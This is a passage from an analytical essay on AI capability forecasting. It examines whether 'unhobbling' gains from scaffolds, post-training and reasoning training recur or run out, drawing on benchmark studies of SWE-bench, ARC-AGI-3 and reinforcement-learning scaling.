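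In the model, unhobbling also can't sustain progress on its own. If computing power and ordinary algorithms stopped improving after year five, the gains from unhobbling would fall to 1.05 OOMs in year six, 0.63 in year seven and 0.38 in year eight. If growth in computing slows around 2030, as Aschenbrenner expected, unhobbling would slow too, after a delay while developers worked through the backlog.

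### Stacked S-curves

Technologies often improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the approach nears its limits. An industry can keep improving for decades if a new S-curve starts as the last one flattens. Reasoning models look like the start of a new curve, since they appeared in late 2024, just as progress from bigger base models seemed to be slowing.

It is hard to know how much luck was involved. Perhaps the industry narrowly escaped a slowdown, and the next one will come when reasoning training levels off. Or perhaps developers would have found something else, because they always have several ideas in reserve and only pursue them seriously when the current one stops producing gains. Letting a model reason at length was an obvious idea, and it's hard to imagine nobody trying it, which favors the second possibility. But developers took about two years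 to get from chain-of-thought prompting to reasoning models, so making the idea work at scale was evidently not trivial.

A smooth record of past gains is weak evidence about whether unhobbling is a one-time stock or a recurring source of progress. Suppose each new method adds 0.2 OOMs in its first year, 0.8 in its second, 0.8 in its third, 0.2 in its fourth, and nothing after that. If a new method starts every two years, total growth is exactly 1 OOM a year from the third year on. Now suppose the method due in year five arrives in year seven. Growth is still 1 OOM in years three and four, with no sign of the coming delay, then 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 over the next four years before it recovers.

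AI has recently depended on a few large methods, so one arriving late could matter a great deal. With hundreds of small methods, such gaps would average out.

Stacked S-curves describe a pattern without explaining why each new curve begins. Developers may start one by adopting an existing idea, but the supply of such ideas may be finite, and the older ones may have been left unused because they don't work very well. Alternatively, a new curve may begin because models have become good enough to benefit from a new method, in which case scaling keeps producing new curves. Only the second explanation supports the view that unhobbling is a recurring source of progress.

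### What happened to the 2024 list

Aschenbrenner's five remaining handicaps allow a rough check, because he wrote them down before anyone knew which ones developers would remove.

| Handicap in mid-2024 | State in late 2026 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Little thinking before answering | Mostly removed | Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer |
| Unable to use a computer | Removed in its original form | Models can work from screenshots and mouse clicks. Aschenbrenner's fuller aim was a colleague that joins video calls, sends messages and uses a company's apps |
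| Only short exchanges | Much reduced | The software tasks that models could complete half the time reached about two hours by August 2025, and newer models have gone further |
| No long-term memory | Partly open | ChatGPT has a form of memory, but models still don't accumulate experience as a person does |
| Not tailored to a user or company | Mostly open | Companies can supply documents and instructions, but a model doesn't grow into a job over months |

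By this count, developers have largely dealt with three of the five handicaps in a little over two years. That is about a third of the list each year, not far from the 40% assumed in both models. The agreement means little, since the handicaps differ greatly in size and deciding how far each has been dealt with is a judgement call. The two that remain are closely related, because a model that could learn lasting lessons from its work would have much of what it needs to adapt to a company.

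Under the depletion model, little should replace the handicaps that developers have dealt with, whereas under the refill model, new ones of comparable value should appear. People have named new ones. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests memory, continual learning, judgement and insight, but admits that nobody quite knows what is missing. At the press briefing for GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that AGI would arrive when AI systems learned continually, a gap that the essay's author had never heard him mention before.

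By 2026, people were identifying more handicaps. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* argues that current models are poor at conceptually novel work and learn far less than people do from the same number of examples. A reply adds weaknesses in episodic memory (memory of particular past events) and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking).

Many of these handicaps are old ones under new names. The lack of continual learning and episodic memory is largely the same problem as the lack of long-term memory. The lack of metacognition overlaps with Aschenbrenner's 2024 complaint that a model left to work alone would go off the rails or get stuck. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach it to notice its errors and make plans.

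Judgement, insight and conceptual novelty are missing from his list, but it isn't clear that they are handicaps. Nobody has an easy way to supply them, and they may be abilities that current models lack. If so, their absence is evidence of a limit, and they don't add to the stock of unhobbling gains.

The clearest new handicaps are smaller. Before reasoning models existed, chatbots did not have to decide how long to think. GPT-5 did, and according to many reports it often misjudged which questions needed more thought, even though it could solve doctoral-level problems in mathematics and science. Another handicap appeared as models wrote more code. If a programmer checks a short piece of code and fits it into the rest of the program, it is enough for the code to give the right output. When models write most of a program, needless repetition and clashing styles can build up until the program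 is hard to maintain, and benchmarks that only mark answers right or wrong don't measure this.

These cases support the idea that removing one handicap exposes another. They don't yet support *r* = 1, because neither looks worth anything close to an OOM of other progress. A larger handicap may have gone unnoticed, as the SIGGRAPH comparison would lead us to expect, but it can't count as evidence until somebody finds it.

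### Could anything refute the recurring-source view?

A critic can object that this view cannot be proved wrong, because its defenders can explain any outcome after the fact. They can call a new method that works the latest unhobbling, and say that a bigger model that disappoints has a handicap developers have not yet removed. If the disappointment lasts for years, they can still say that the right method is especially hard to find.

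This objection is serious, especially for the complements argument, which implies that good models will sometimes look bad. The remedy is to say beforehand what would count as a failure. Aschenbrenner partly did this when he forecast that models would work like colleagues by the end of 2027 and described the outcome if unhobbling fell short as "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". Those who defend the general view that unhobbling is a recurring source of progress need to do something similar.

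The most direct test of this view would be to take an old and a new base model and apply both the old and the new post-training and scaffolds to each. Suppose the old model scores 30 with the old methods and 45 with the new ones, while the new model scores 40 with the old methods. If the gains add, the new model should score 55 with the new methods. If it scores 75, the new methods are worth 15 points on the old model and 35 on the new one, as we would expect if scaling and unhobbling are complements. Additive gains across many tasks and several generations of models would count heavily against the view.

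METR compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, which is only half of this design. The other half is to make the same comparison on a second base model, using the same post-training methods. Companies have the models to do this, but they would need a test on which both versions score well below the maximum, since scores near the maximum could hide a real difference.

A slower test follows from the refill model. If *r* is about 1, total growth should stay near twice the rate of other progress. If computing power and base models kept improving as before for several years while total growth fell towards the rate of those inputs alone, *r* would have to be small. Someone defending the claim that *r* is about 1 could always blame a delay, so they should say in advance how long a delay they would allow. Two years would be reasonable, since developers took roughly that long to turn chain-of-thought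 prompting into reasoning training.

A handicap that survives several generations of models and many attempts to remove it would also count against the view. Ruthenis believes that a lack of conceptual novelty is such a handicap. He argues that all the mathematics AI has produced so far combines known pieces in known ways, including OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He thinks it significant that AI produced a result this large before even a small new concept. A reply points out that the work also required thousands of agents to stay on course together, so models had gained a kind of long-range coordination that sceptics might have expected them to lack. Ruthenis himself doubts that his distinction between novel and stale work is quite right, which makes it difficult to use as a test.

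Sceptics have a similar problem, because they can maintain that "models lack real insight" after any achievement by relabelling it as routine. In the same exchange, a commenter with theoretical beliefs about the limits of language models admits that he finds it hard to turn those beliefs into predictions. He suspects that any predictions he might have made in 2021 about mathematics and hacking would not have done very well.

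Another reply to Ruthenis proposes a test that could count against either side. Developers would remove everything about one deep subject, such as general relativity, from a model's training data, then give the trained model one textbook on the subject and ask it to do the work of a competent graduate research assistant. The commenter expects language models to fail because the hard part is finding the right way to set up a problem, which PhD students regularly learn to do. If a model succeeded with only a small addition, such as a better memory, the apparent lack of ability would turn out to be a handicap. If several generations failed with every aid developers could think of, it would be hard to keep calling the problem a handicap. The experiment would be expensive because it requires a new training run and a thorough search for stray traces of the subject.

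## Do the gains from prompting and scaffolding last?

Scaffolds are the easiest kind of unhobbling to track over time, because researchers can use the same scaffold with an old model and a new one. If unhobbling is a one-time stock of gains, a given scaffold should help less as models improve, but if it is a recurring source, scaffolds should keep helping, especially on tasks that earlier models could not attempt.

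A shrinking advantage can mean two different things, however. Suppose an old model solves 40% of a set of tasks in a simple loop and 55% in an elaborate scaffold, while a new model solves 60% in either. The scaffold's advantage has fallen from 15 points to zero. The developer may have trained the new model to do what the scaffold made the old one do, such as running tests before submitting code. In that case, the model has absorbed the scaffold's gain, which still accounts for most of the rise from 40% to 60%. Or the new model may simply be larger and not need the help, in which case the scaffold only gave its users a gain earlier than scaling would have. The scores are the same in both cases, but unhobbling makes a lasting contribution to the trend only in the first.

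### Historical estimates, 2023–2024

The first estimates are for models that developers have since replaced. *Situational Awareness* summarized the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which it credited to Epoch AI, as finding typical gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training computation on many benchmarks.

Many of these gains required extra computation every time the model ran. Chain-of-thought prompting improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than 9 times the training computation would have, but each answer took about 10 times as much computation. An agent scaffold called LATS was equivalent to using more than 10 times the training computation on a programming test, but took about 80 times as much computation per answer. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding such methods, but left open how the gains change as models grow.

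METR (2024) measured how much post-training and scaffolding each improved GPT-4's performance on its agent tasks. With the same basic scaffold throughout, OpenAI's post-training raised the model's score from 5% to 30% by June 2023. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that rated eight possible actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point increase was not statistically significant. Post-training therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain.

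That share may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, which could probably have done better than 5%. Still, two publicly available agent scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model's abilities once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, although it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

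### Shrinking gains on familiar coding tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks the effect of scaffolds across several generations of models by comparing two series of results on SWE-bench. One series runs the strongest model available at each date in a simple loop, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other runs the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then.

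The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent on this benchmark. In AISI's most recent tests, which covered models released up to October 2025, the success rates of the simple loop and the better scaffolds had started to converge.

AISI doesn't claim to know why. Scaffolds may really add less to stronger models. But the benchmark may also be nearing saturation, which would narrow the gap between the two series, or scaffold developers may not yet have caught up with the latest models. AISI thinks scaffolding could still be a key factor at the frontier.

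Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, collected scores that bear on the saturation question from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an elaborate scaffold called OpenHands solved 66.4% of the problems and a minimal one called mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8%. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 70.4% and 64.9%, so the advantage fell from 13.6 points to 5.5. The advantage also shrank when measured in odds (problems solved divided by problems unsolved), a fairer comparison because percentage points understate gains near the top of a scale. The odds of success with OpenHands were about 1.8 times those with mini-SWE-agent for the older model and 1.3 times for the newer one.

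Their own experiments give clearer evidence. They ran ten open-weight models, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a commercial-grade scaffold. On 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark for repairing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. The pattern was less regular for DeepSeek. The weakest model gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 34.3% of the problems with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two problems. Saturation can't explain that small difference, because the model still failed about two-thirds of the problems.

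METR found much the same when it tested the complaint that its time horizons are too low because it doesn't use the best commercial scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two coding products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR resampled its results many times to see how much of any difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more complicated scaffold in only 14.5%.

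The commercial products were at some disadvantage because companies designed them for people who check in on the work, and METR ran them unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. METR also describes its adaptations of the products as rough. A shortage of tokens was not what held back Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, since giving it four times as many barely changed the result. So for two capable models, a company's product engineering added little to what a simple or general scaffold supplied. The comparison doesn't show that models can do without a scaffold, since every model had one.

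### Savings that accuracy scores hide

Scaffolds may still reduce the number of tokens a model needs to solve a task after they stop raising its scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but changed the number of tokens it used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found something similar in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so these switches were worth about two years of that progress. Choice of scaffold also explained more of the variation in performance at a given price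 than choice of model.

These are large effects, but the figure of 100 depends heavily on the baseline. Nearly all the comparisons start from one particular general scaffold, and the specialised scaffolds may suit little besides their own benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of scaffold makes a large difference in 2026, but they say they have too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds are improving or how much room for improvement is left.

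### Larger gains on newer tasks

Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison on two newer kinds of task, and the pattern reversed. In ProgramBench, the agent has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, often in tens of thousands of lines of code. Weaker models did no better with OpenCode than with the minimal scaffold, and only the latest models benefited consistently. On the full benchmark, switching to OpenCode raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 7.3 points and Qwen3.7-Max's by 8.8. On software repair, the same switch had raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 0.6 points. On a third benchmark, of open-ended tasks in existing code repositories, models in each family also began to benefit once they were strong enough.

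To find out where the gain came from, the researchers added components to the minimal scaffold one at a time. Tools for reading and editing files raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. The largest gains, 5.9 and 4.5 points, came from specialised helper agents that studied the original program's behaviour and compared the copy with it. General-purpose helpers lowered the scores. So did compressing the record of earlier work, probably because it discarded requirements that the model needed later.

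Better direction seems to have mattered more than extra effort. When recreating jq, a data-processing program, the model in the minimal scaffold ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved, then wrote a version that passed 25% of the tests. With the added components, the model ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%.

This evidence supports the recurring-source view, since a stronger model gained from scaffolding that did nothing for a weaker one. But the helpers that worked best had knowledge of this kind of task built in, so people would have to design others for the next kind. Gains that require new human work for each kind of task can recur for a long time, but they won't arrive automatically with each bigger model. The gains here are also modest compared with the almost 40% that AISI measured in late 2024.

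In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and tested it on general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The prediction roughly held on the easier tasks, where the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 4 to 13 points for the three flagship models and 23 points for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. But on the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, 28 points.

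That headline figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the same tasks, so sensitivity to the scaffold seems to be a trait of particular model families more than of strong models in general. Starace's results refute the idea that the gap must shrink as models improve, but they don't establish that it grows.

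Both studies also switched off the models' reasoning modes. Scaffolds that make a model plan its work and check the results do some of what a reasoning model does unprompted, so the measured gains are probably larger than users would get with reasoning switched on. METR's comparison also used long tasks and found no gain, so task length alone doesn't restore the scaffolds' advantage.

Another way to look for unused ability is to count the problems a model solves under any of several scaffolds. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that a single model solved 184 software issues under at least one of five scaffolds, but only 147 under the best one. The difference of 37 is an upper estimate of what better scaffolding could recover. Some of it may be luck, because five attempts under the same scaffold would also solve more problems than one.

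### ARC-AGI: a new gain or an artefact?

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles. In February 2026, a system that Johan Land had built around existing models scored 72.9% on the second version, and nine days later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. This isn't a comparison between a plain model and a scaffolded one, because Deep Think is itself a mode that uses a great deal of computation on each answer. The nine-day gap only reflects when each system was ready, so it doesn't show how quickly a better model can make a scaffold obsolete.

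ARC-AGI-3 gives a better comparison because the same model was tested in two scaffolds. An agent explores simple games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
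|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense the history when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also cost less, about $23,000 compared with $26,000.

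OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard test handicapped its models. When the test was run on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. The test also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

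OpenAI's explanation is convincing, even though the company has an interest in higher scores. Its models train with both features and use them in ChatGPT and Codex, so the test removed something they normally have. People who take the test also remember what they were thinking a move ago. Another hint in the table is that Astra did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that does all its thinking in visible notes loses nothing when the test discards private reasoning. This is a guess, and at higher settings the benefits of reasoning evidently outweighed the loss.

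ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for its rules. A common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. It now reports both results because they measure different things.

Most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is therefore an artefact of the test if the question is what unhobbling added in September 2026. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history were real unhobbling, but OpenAI had introduced them earlier. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

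The two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 37. Astra's larger gain would be expected if scaffolds and better models were complements, but the two figures come from different sets of games, and Astra's gain could hardly have been larger because the score is capped at 100%.

### Absorbed into training

Chain of thought is the clearest case of a prompting gain being absorbed into training. In 2022 users had to ask a model to show its reasoning, but models trained to reason now do so unprompted. The benefit of the prompt had become unreliable even before reasoning models appeared. In 2024, *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* tested the prompt on GPT-4, which had to predict people's judgements about how robots should behave. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 sometimes reasoned before giving its score,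 sometimes explained the score afterwards, and sometimes gave no reasoning. When it was required to give reasons first, its performance, measured as a correlation, was 0.15 lower than with no such prompt.

That is one judgement task on one model, so we can infer little from it about mathematics, where the prompt had helped most. A prompt that no longer helps is also weak evidence that the underlying gain has gone, because a reasoning model already thinks step by step without being told. To measure what chain of thought contributes today, one would have to stop a reasoning model from reasoning.

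Something similar may be happening to scaffolds. Hu and colleagues suggest that OpenCode adds little on software repair partly because developers have trained their models specifically for such tasks. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to the model. If developers do this, scaffolds should add little on tasks the models have been trained for and more on tasks developers haven't yet covered, which is roughly what Hu and colleagues found. But the evidence that models are absorbing scaffold gains is circumstantial, since scaling alone could explain why stronger models need less help with routine repairs.

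A more direct test is to train a model to imitate a scaffolded version of itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) sets up this test with a base model and a scaffold as the teacher, and trains a student of the same size on the records of their work. If the student matches the teacher, the scaffold was supplying a procedure that a model of that size could learn, and if it can't, the scaffold was adding capacity that the model lacked. The student may also have the capacity but need more reasoning steps to do what the scaffold did, in which case training moves the scaffold's computation into a longer chain of thought instead of eliminating it.

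Absorption may also make a model more dependent on its scaffold. OpenAI trained its models to rely on retained reasoning, and they did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 without it. A company that trains its model inside its own coding product could produce the same effect on a larger scale. The evidence on Claude Code is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models running in Claude Code scored exceptionally high on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, but METR found no advantage over a simple loop. Both findings can be right, because the tasks and the rival scaffolds differed.

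Extending a trend measured with a simple loop can therefore overstate future progress. Suppose the best agents improve from 55% to 75% over two years, while models in a simple loop improve from 40% to 73%. The simple-loop score rises by 33 points and the best-agent score by 20, because developers were absorbing the old scaffolds' gains into training or making the scaffolds unnecessary by scaling. A forecaster who extends the simple-loop trend assumes that this catch-up can continue, but the gap is now only two points. In AISI's comparison, too, the simple-loop scores must have risen faster than the others while the gap was closing.

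Models could eventually build their own scaffolds, and there is some early evidence of how much that would help. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. Across 57 runs, the weaker model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 76.3%, and the best scaffold lifted it above the full GPT-5.4 without one. One benchmark had an explicit shortcut, and once the scaffold exploited it consistently, the small model scored close to 100%. Using strong models to build scaffolds is a cheap way to improve small models, but it doesn't push the frontier forward, because the ability came partly from a stronger builder.

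A developer's scaffold would become redundant if the model could organise its work equally well alone. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) finds that GPT-5.6 Sol has not reached that point. One scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 told the model how to organise its work. The model had all the information and tools to work this out itself, but it still did better with the scaffold. A small general change to the agent's prompt also raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 comparisons and in seven of eight on a set of mazes, though it used more tokens. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the same change raised some scores slightly and lowered others slightly.

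## Was reasoning training a one-time jump?

Reasoning training is the largest unhobbling so far, and Aschenbrenner forecast something like it shortly before it arrived. In Situational Awareness, he used the term "test-time compute overhang" for the unused room for models to think longer, and guessed that it might be worth about three orders of magnitude of pretraining. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week, so a few thousand tokens equal about half an hour of work and hundreds of thousands equal a week. He thought small algorithmic changes might be enough to let models think for that long.

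OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI explained in 2025 that telling earlier models, such as the original GPT-4, to think for longer had brought sharply diminishing returns. Reinforcement learning taught models to write long chains of reasoning, and their answers kept improving as the chains got longer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek got this result with its R1 model by rewarding only correct final answers, not the steps in between.

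The jump happened because developers rapidly increased the computation used in reasoning training and because the trained models used far more computation on each answer. Either source of gains could run out without the other.

### Reading the gain off a curve

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models. They start with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and plot each model's benchmark score against its training computation. They fit an S-shaped curve *f* through the points. Then they pick a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 and GPT-4o. If o1 scores *s*, an ordinary model would need computation *f*⁻¹(*s*) to match it. Dividing this by *C*, GPT-4o's own training computation, gives

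gain = *f*⁻¹(*s*) / *C*.

The estimated gain depends heavily on how steep the curve is. On a logistic S-curve, the natural logarithm of the odds of success rises by a constant amount with each OOM of computation. Suppose an ordinary model scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 82%, which raises that logarithm by about 1.5. If the curve rises by 1.5 per OOM, the gain is equivalent to one OOM of computation, or tenfold. If it rises by only 1 per OOM, the gain is about 33-fold, and if it rises by 2, about 6-fold.

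Ho and Berg estimated that o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA was equivalent to having about 9 times as much effective compute. They also compared other pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used two sets of competition mathematics problems. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Effective compute would take roughly a year to grow that much at the rate Aschenbrenner had estimated. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more computation to train than the ordinary ones.

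The range is wide for several reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows which base model each reasoning model came from. For instance, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Some models may have seen the test questions in training. The method also attributes all of the improvement within a model family to more computation, even though later models had better algorithms too. That makes the curve too steep, so the estimated gain from reasoning may be too low.

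The gain was broad but uneven. Among benchmarks that Epoch AI had run on both reasoning and non-reasoning models, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning barely helped models guess where a photograph was taken or write engaging fiction. Benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, as does reasoning training, so the gain on ordinary work may well be smaller.

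### How much came from thinking longer?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", which makes it possible to roughly separate the gains from training and from longer thinking. Ho and Berg attribute about half the gain to each. Since gains multiply, a tenfold total gain means a little over threefold from each.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used the same Epoch AI data in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) and attributed a much larger share of the improvement to thinking. He plotted scores against the number of tokens each model wrote. The older Claude scored only slightly below the line through the newer one's results, so training had added little at an equal number of tokens. Most of the improvement came from the newer model's ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

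Part of this disagreement is about how to classify the same gains. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ho and Berg attribute the benefit of those tokens to training, while Ord attributes it to thinking. Separating the two is also a bit artificial, since the training made long chains of thought useful.

In Ho and Berg's figures, extended thinking multiplied Claude's output by 10 to 20 (1 to 1.3 OOMs), for a gain equivalent to about 0.5 OOMs of pretraining. At that rate, four OOMs of thinking would be worth 1.5 to 2 OOMs of pretraining, not the three that Aschenbrenner forecast. He took his rate from the board game Hex, where thinking substituted better for training. One pair of Claude models is thin evidence, but it suggests that he was right about the handicap, though he overestimated its size.

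The first reasoning models didn't use up the overhang either. Ho and Berg's comparison included a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, that is about 11 hours of thought, far less than the months he had in mind.

### A catch-up that had to end

Developers could scale up reasoning training very quickly at first because ordinary training runs were already enormous when it began. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on reasoning training from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions.

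OpenAI reported that it trained o3 with ten times the computation of o1, almost certainly meaning reasoning training, and it released o3 four months after o1. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI expected scaleups of that size to continue only until reasoning training caught up with the total computation used to train frontier models, which was growing about fourfold a year. After that, reasoning training could grow no faster than the total.

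The date depends on how much computation the first reasoning training used, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. You's calculation instead used an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 20% of the computation used to pretrain its base model, and cost around $1 million. Two other reasoning models took much less, but their developers had first trained them on worked solutions from existing reasoning models, so they are poor evidence of how much computation a frontier model requires.

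The largest training runs used more than 10^26 operations, about 2.2 OOMs above R1's reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months (3 OOMs a year) and the largest runs grew fourfold a year (0.6 OOMs), the gap would close at 2.4 OOMs a year and disappear in about 11 months. It would take about 8 months if reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every three months, and about 15 if it did so every five. This fits You's expectation of convergence by 2026.

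After convergence, reasoning compute would grow by a fifth as many OOMs per year as before. If each OOM brings the same improvement, progress from scaling reasoning training would also slow to a fifth of its former pace. This is a very clear case of the depletion model, except that what runs out is room to add compute to a stage of training that started with little, and that room doesn't depend on how much latent ability the model has.

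You did not forecast that progress would stop. Better data and algorithms might have caused most of the improvement so far, in which case slower growth in computation would matter less. He also thought scaling might stall earlier if developers ran short of suitable problems, or if the side experiments needed to choose problems and rewards cost far more than the main training run.

### Ord's exchange rates

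Ord estimated the gain from each tenfold scaleup using two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. Both plot scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In one, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and in the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord read the reinforcement learning line as half as steep, so a given improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning as of thinking. Ten times more reinforcement learning then improves scores about as much as three times more thinking, and 10,000 times more matches 100 times more thinking.

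Taken exactly, the o1 figures are slightly more favorable than Ord's rounder number, since 33 points in two OOMs implies 60 points in about 3.6 OOMs, or 4,000-fold. But a later OpenAI chart supports his number, because o1 and o3 together climbed from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of reinforcement learning. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as his rule predicts for a tenfold scaleup. The same threefold reduction appeared between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker support because it fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times the reinforcement learning of o3, and he inferred that scaleup from the rule.

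Next he compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each numbered GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining computation than the one before. Earlier research suggested that about 1,000 times more thinking could replace such a step. Doubling the orders of magnitude converts this to 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. The result depends heavily on the 1,000 figure. At Aschenbrenner's rate for Hex, the step would take about 250 times more thinking and so about 63,000 times more reinforcement learning. Either increase would be far out of reach for a stage that already costs as much as pretraining.

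That last condition matters because the early scaleups added almost nothing to the total cost. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the cost of the whole training run.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training cost | Increase in total cost from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
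| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, every step in the table brings the same benefit, equivalent to three times as much thinking. A company that serves millions of users would gladly pay 10% more for training to avoid tripling the cost of every answer, but it might not pay 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached parity in July 2025, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps another jump or two from scaling reinforcement learning by 10 or 100 times beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

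He partly explains the poor returns by how little the model learns from each attempt. Reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as predicting the next token. But a constant 10,000-fold disadvantage would only shift the curve of scores against computation to the right, without making it shallower.

Longer attempts could make the slope of scores against computation shallower. Suppose the average length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps *n*. Total computation then grows as *n*², so 100 times more computation allows only 10 times more steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is half what it would be if attempts stayed the same length. If this explanation is right, the small gains from added computation are partly the result of a design choice, and developers could increase them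 by limiting how long the model thinks during training.

### Which part was one-off?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied to Ord and accepted much of his analysis. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often seems to use computation more efficiently than further reinforcement learning. Models also need long outputs to benefit from reinforcement learning on harder tasks, and users pay for those outputs each time they run the model.

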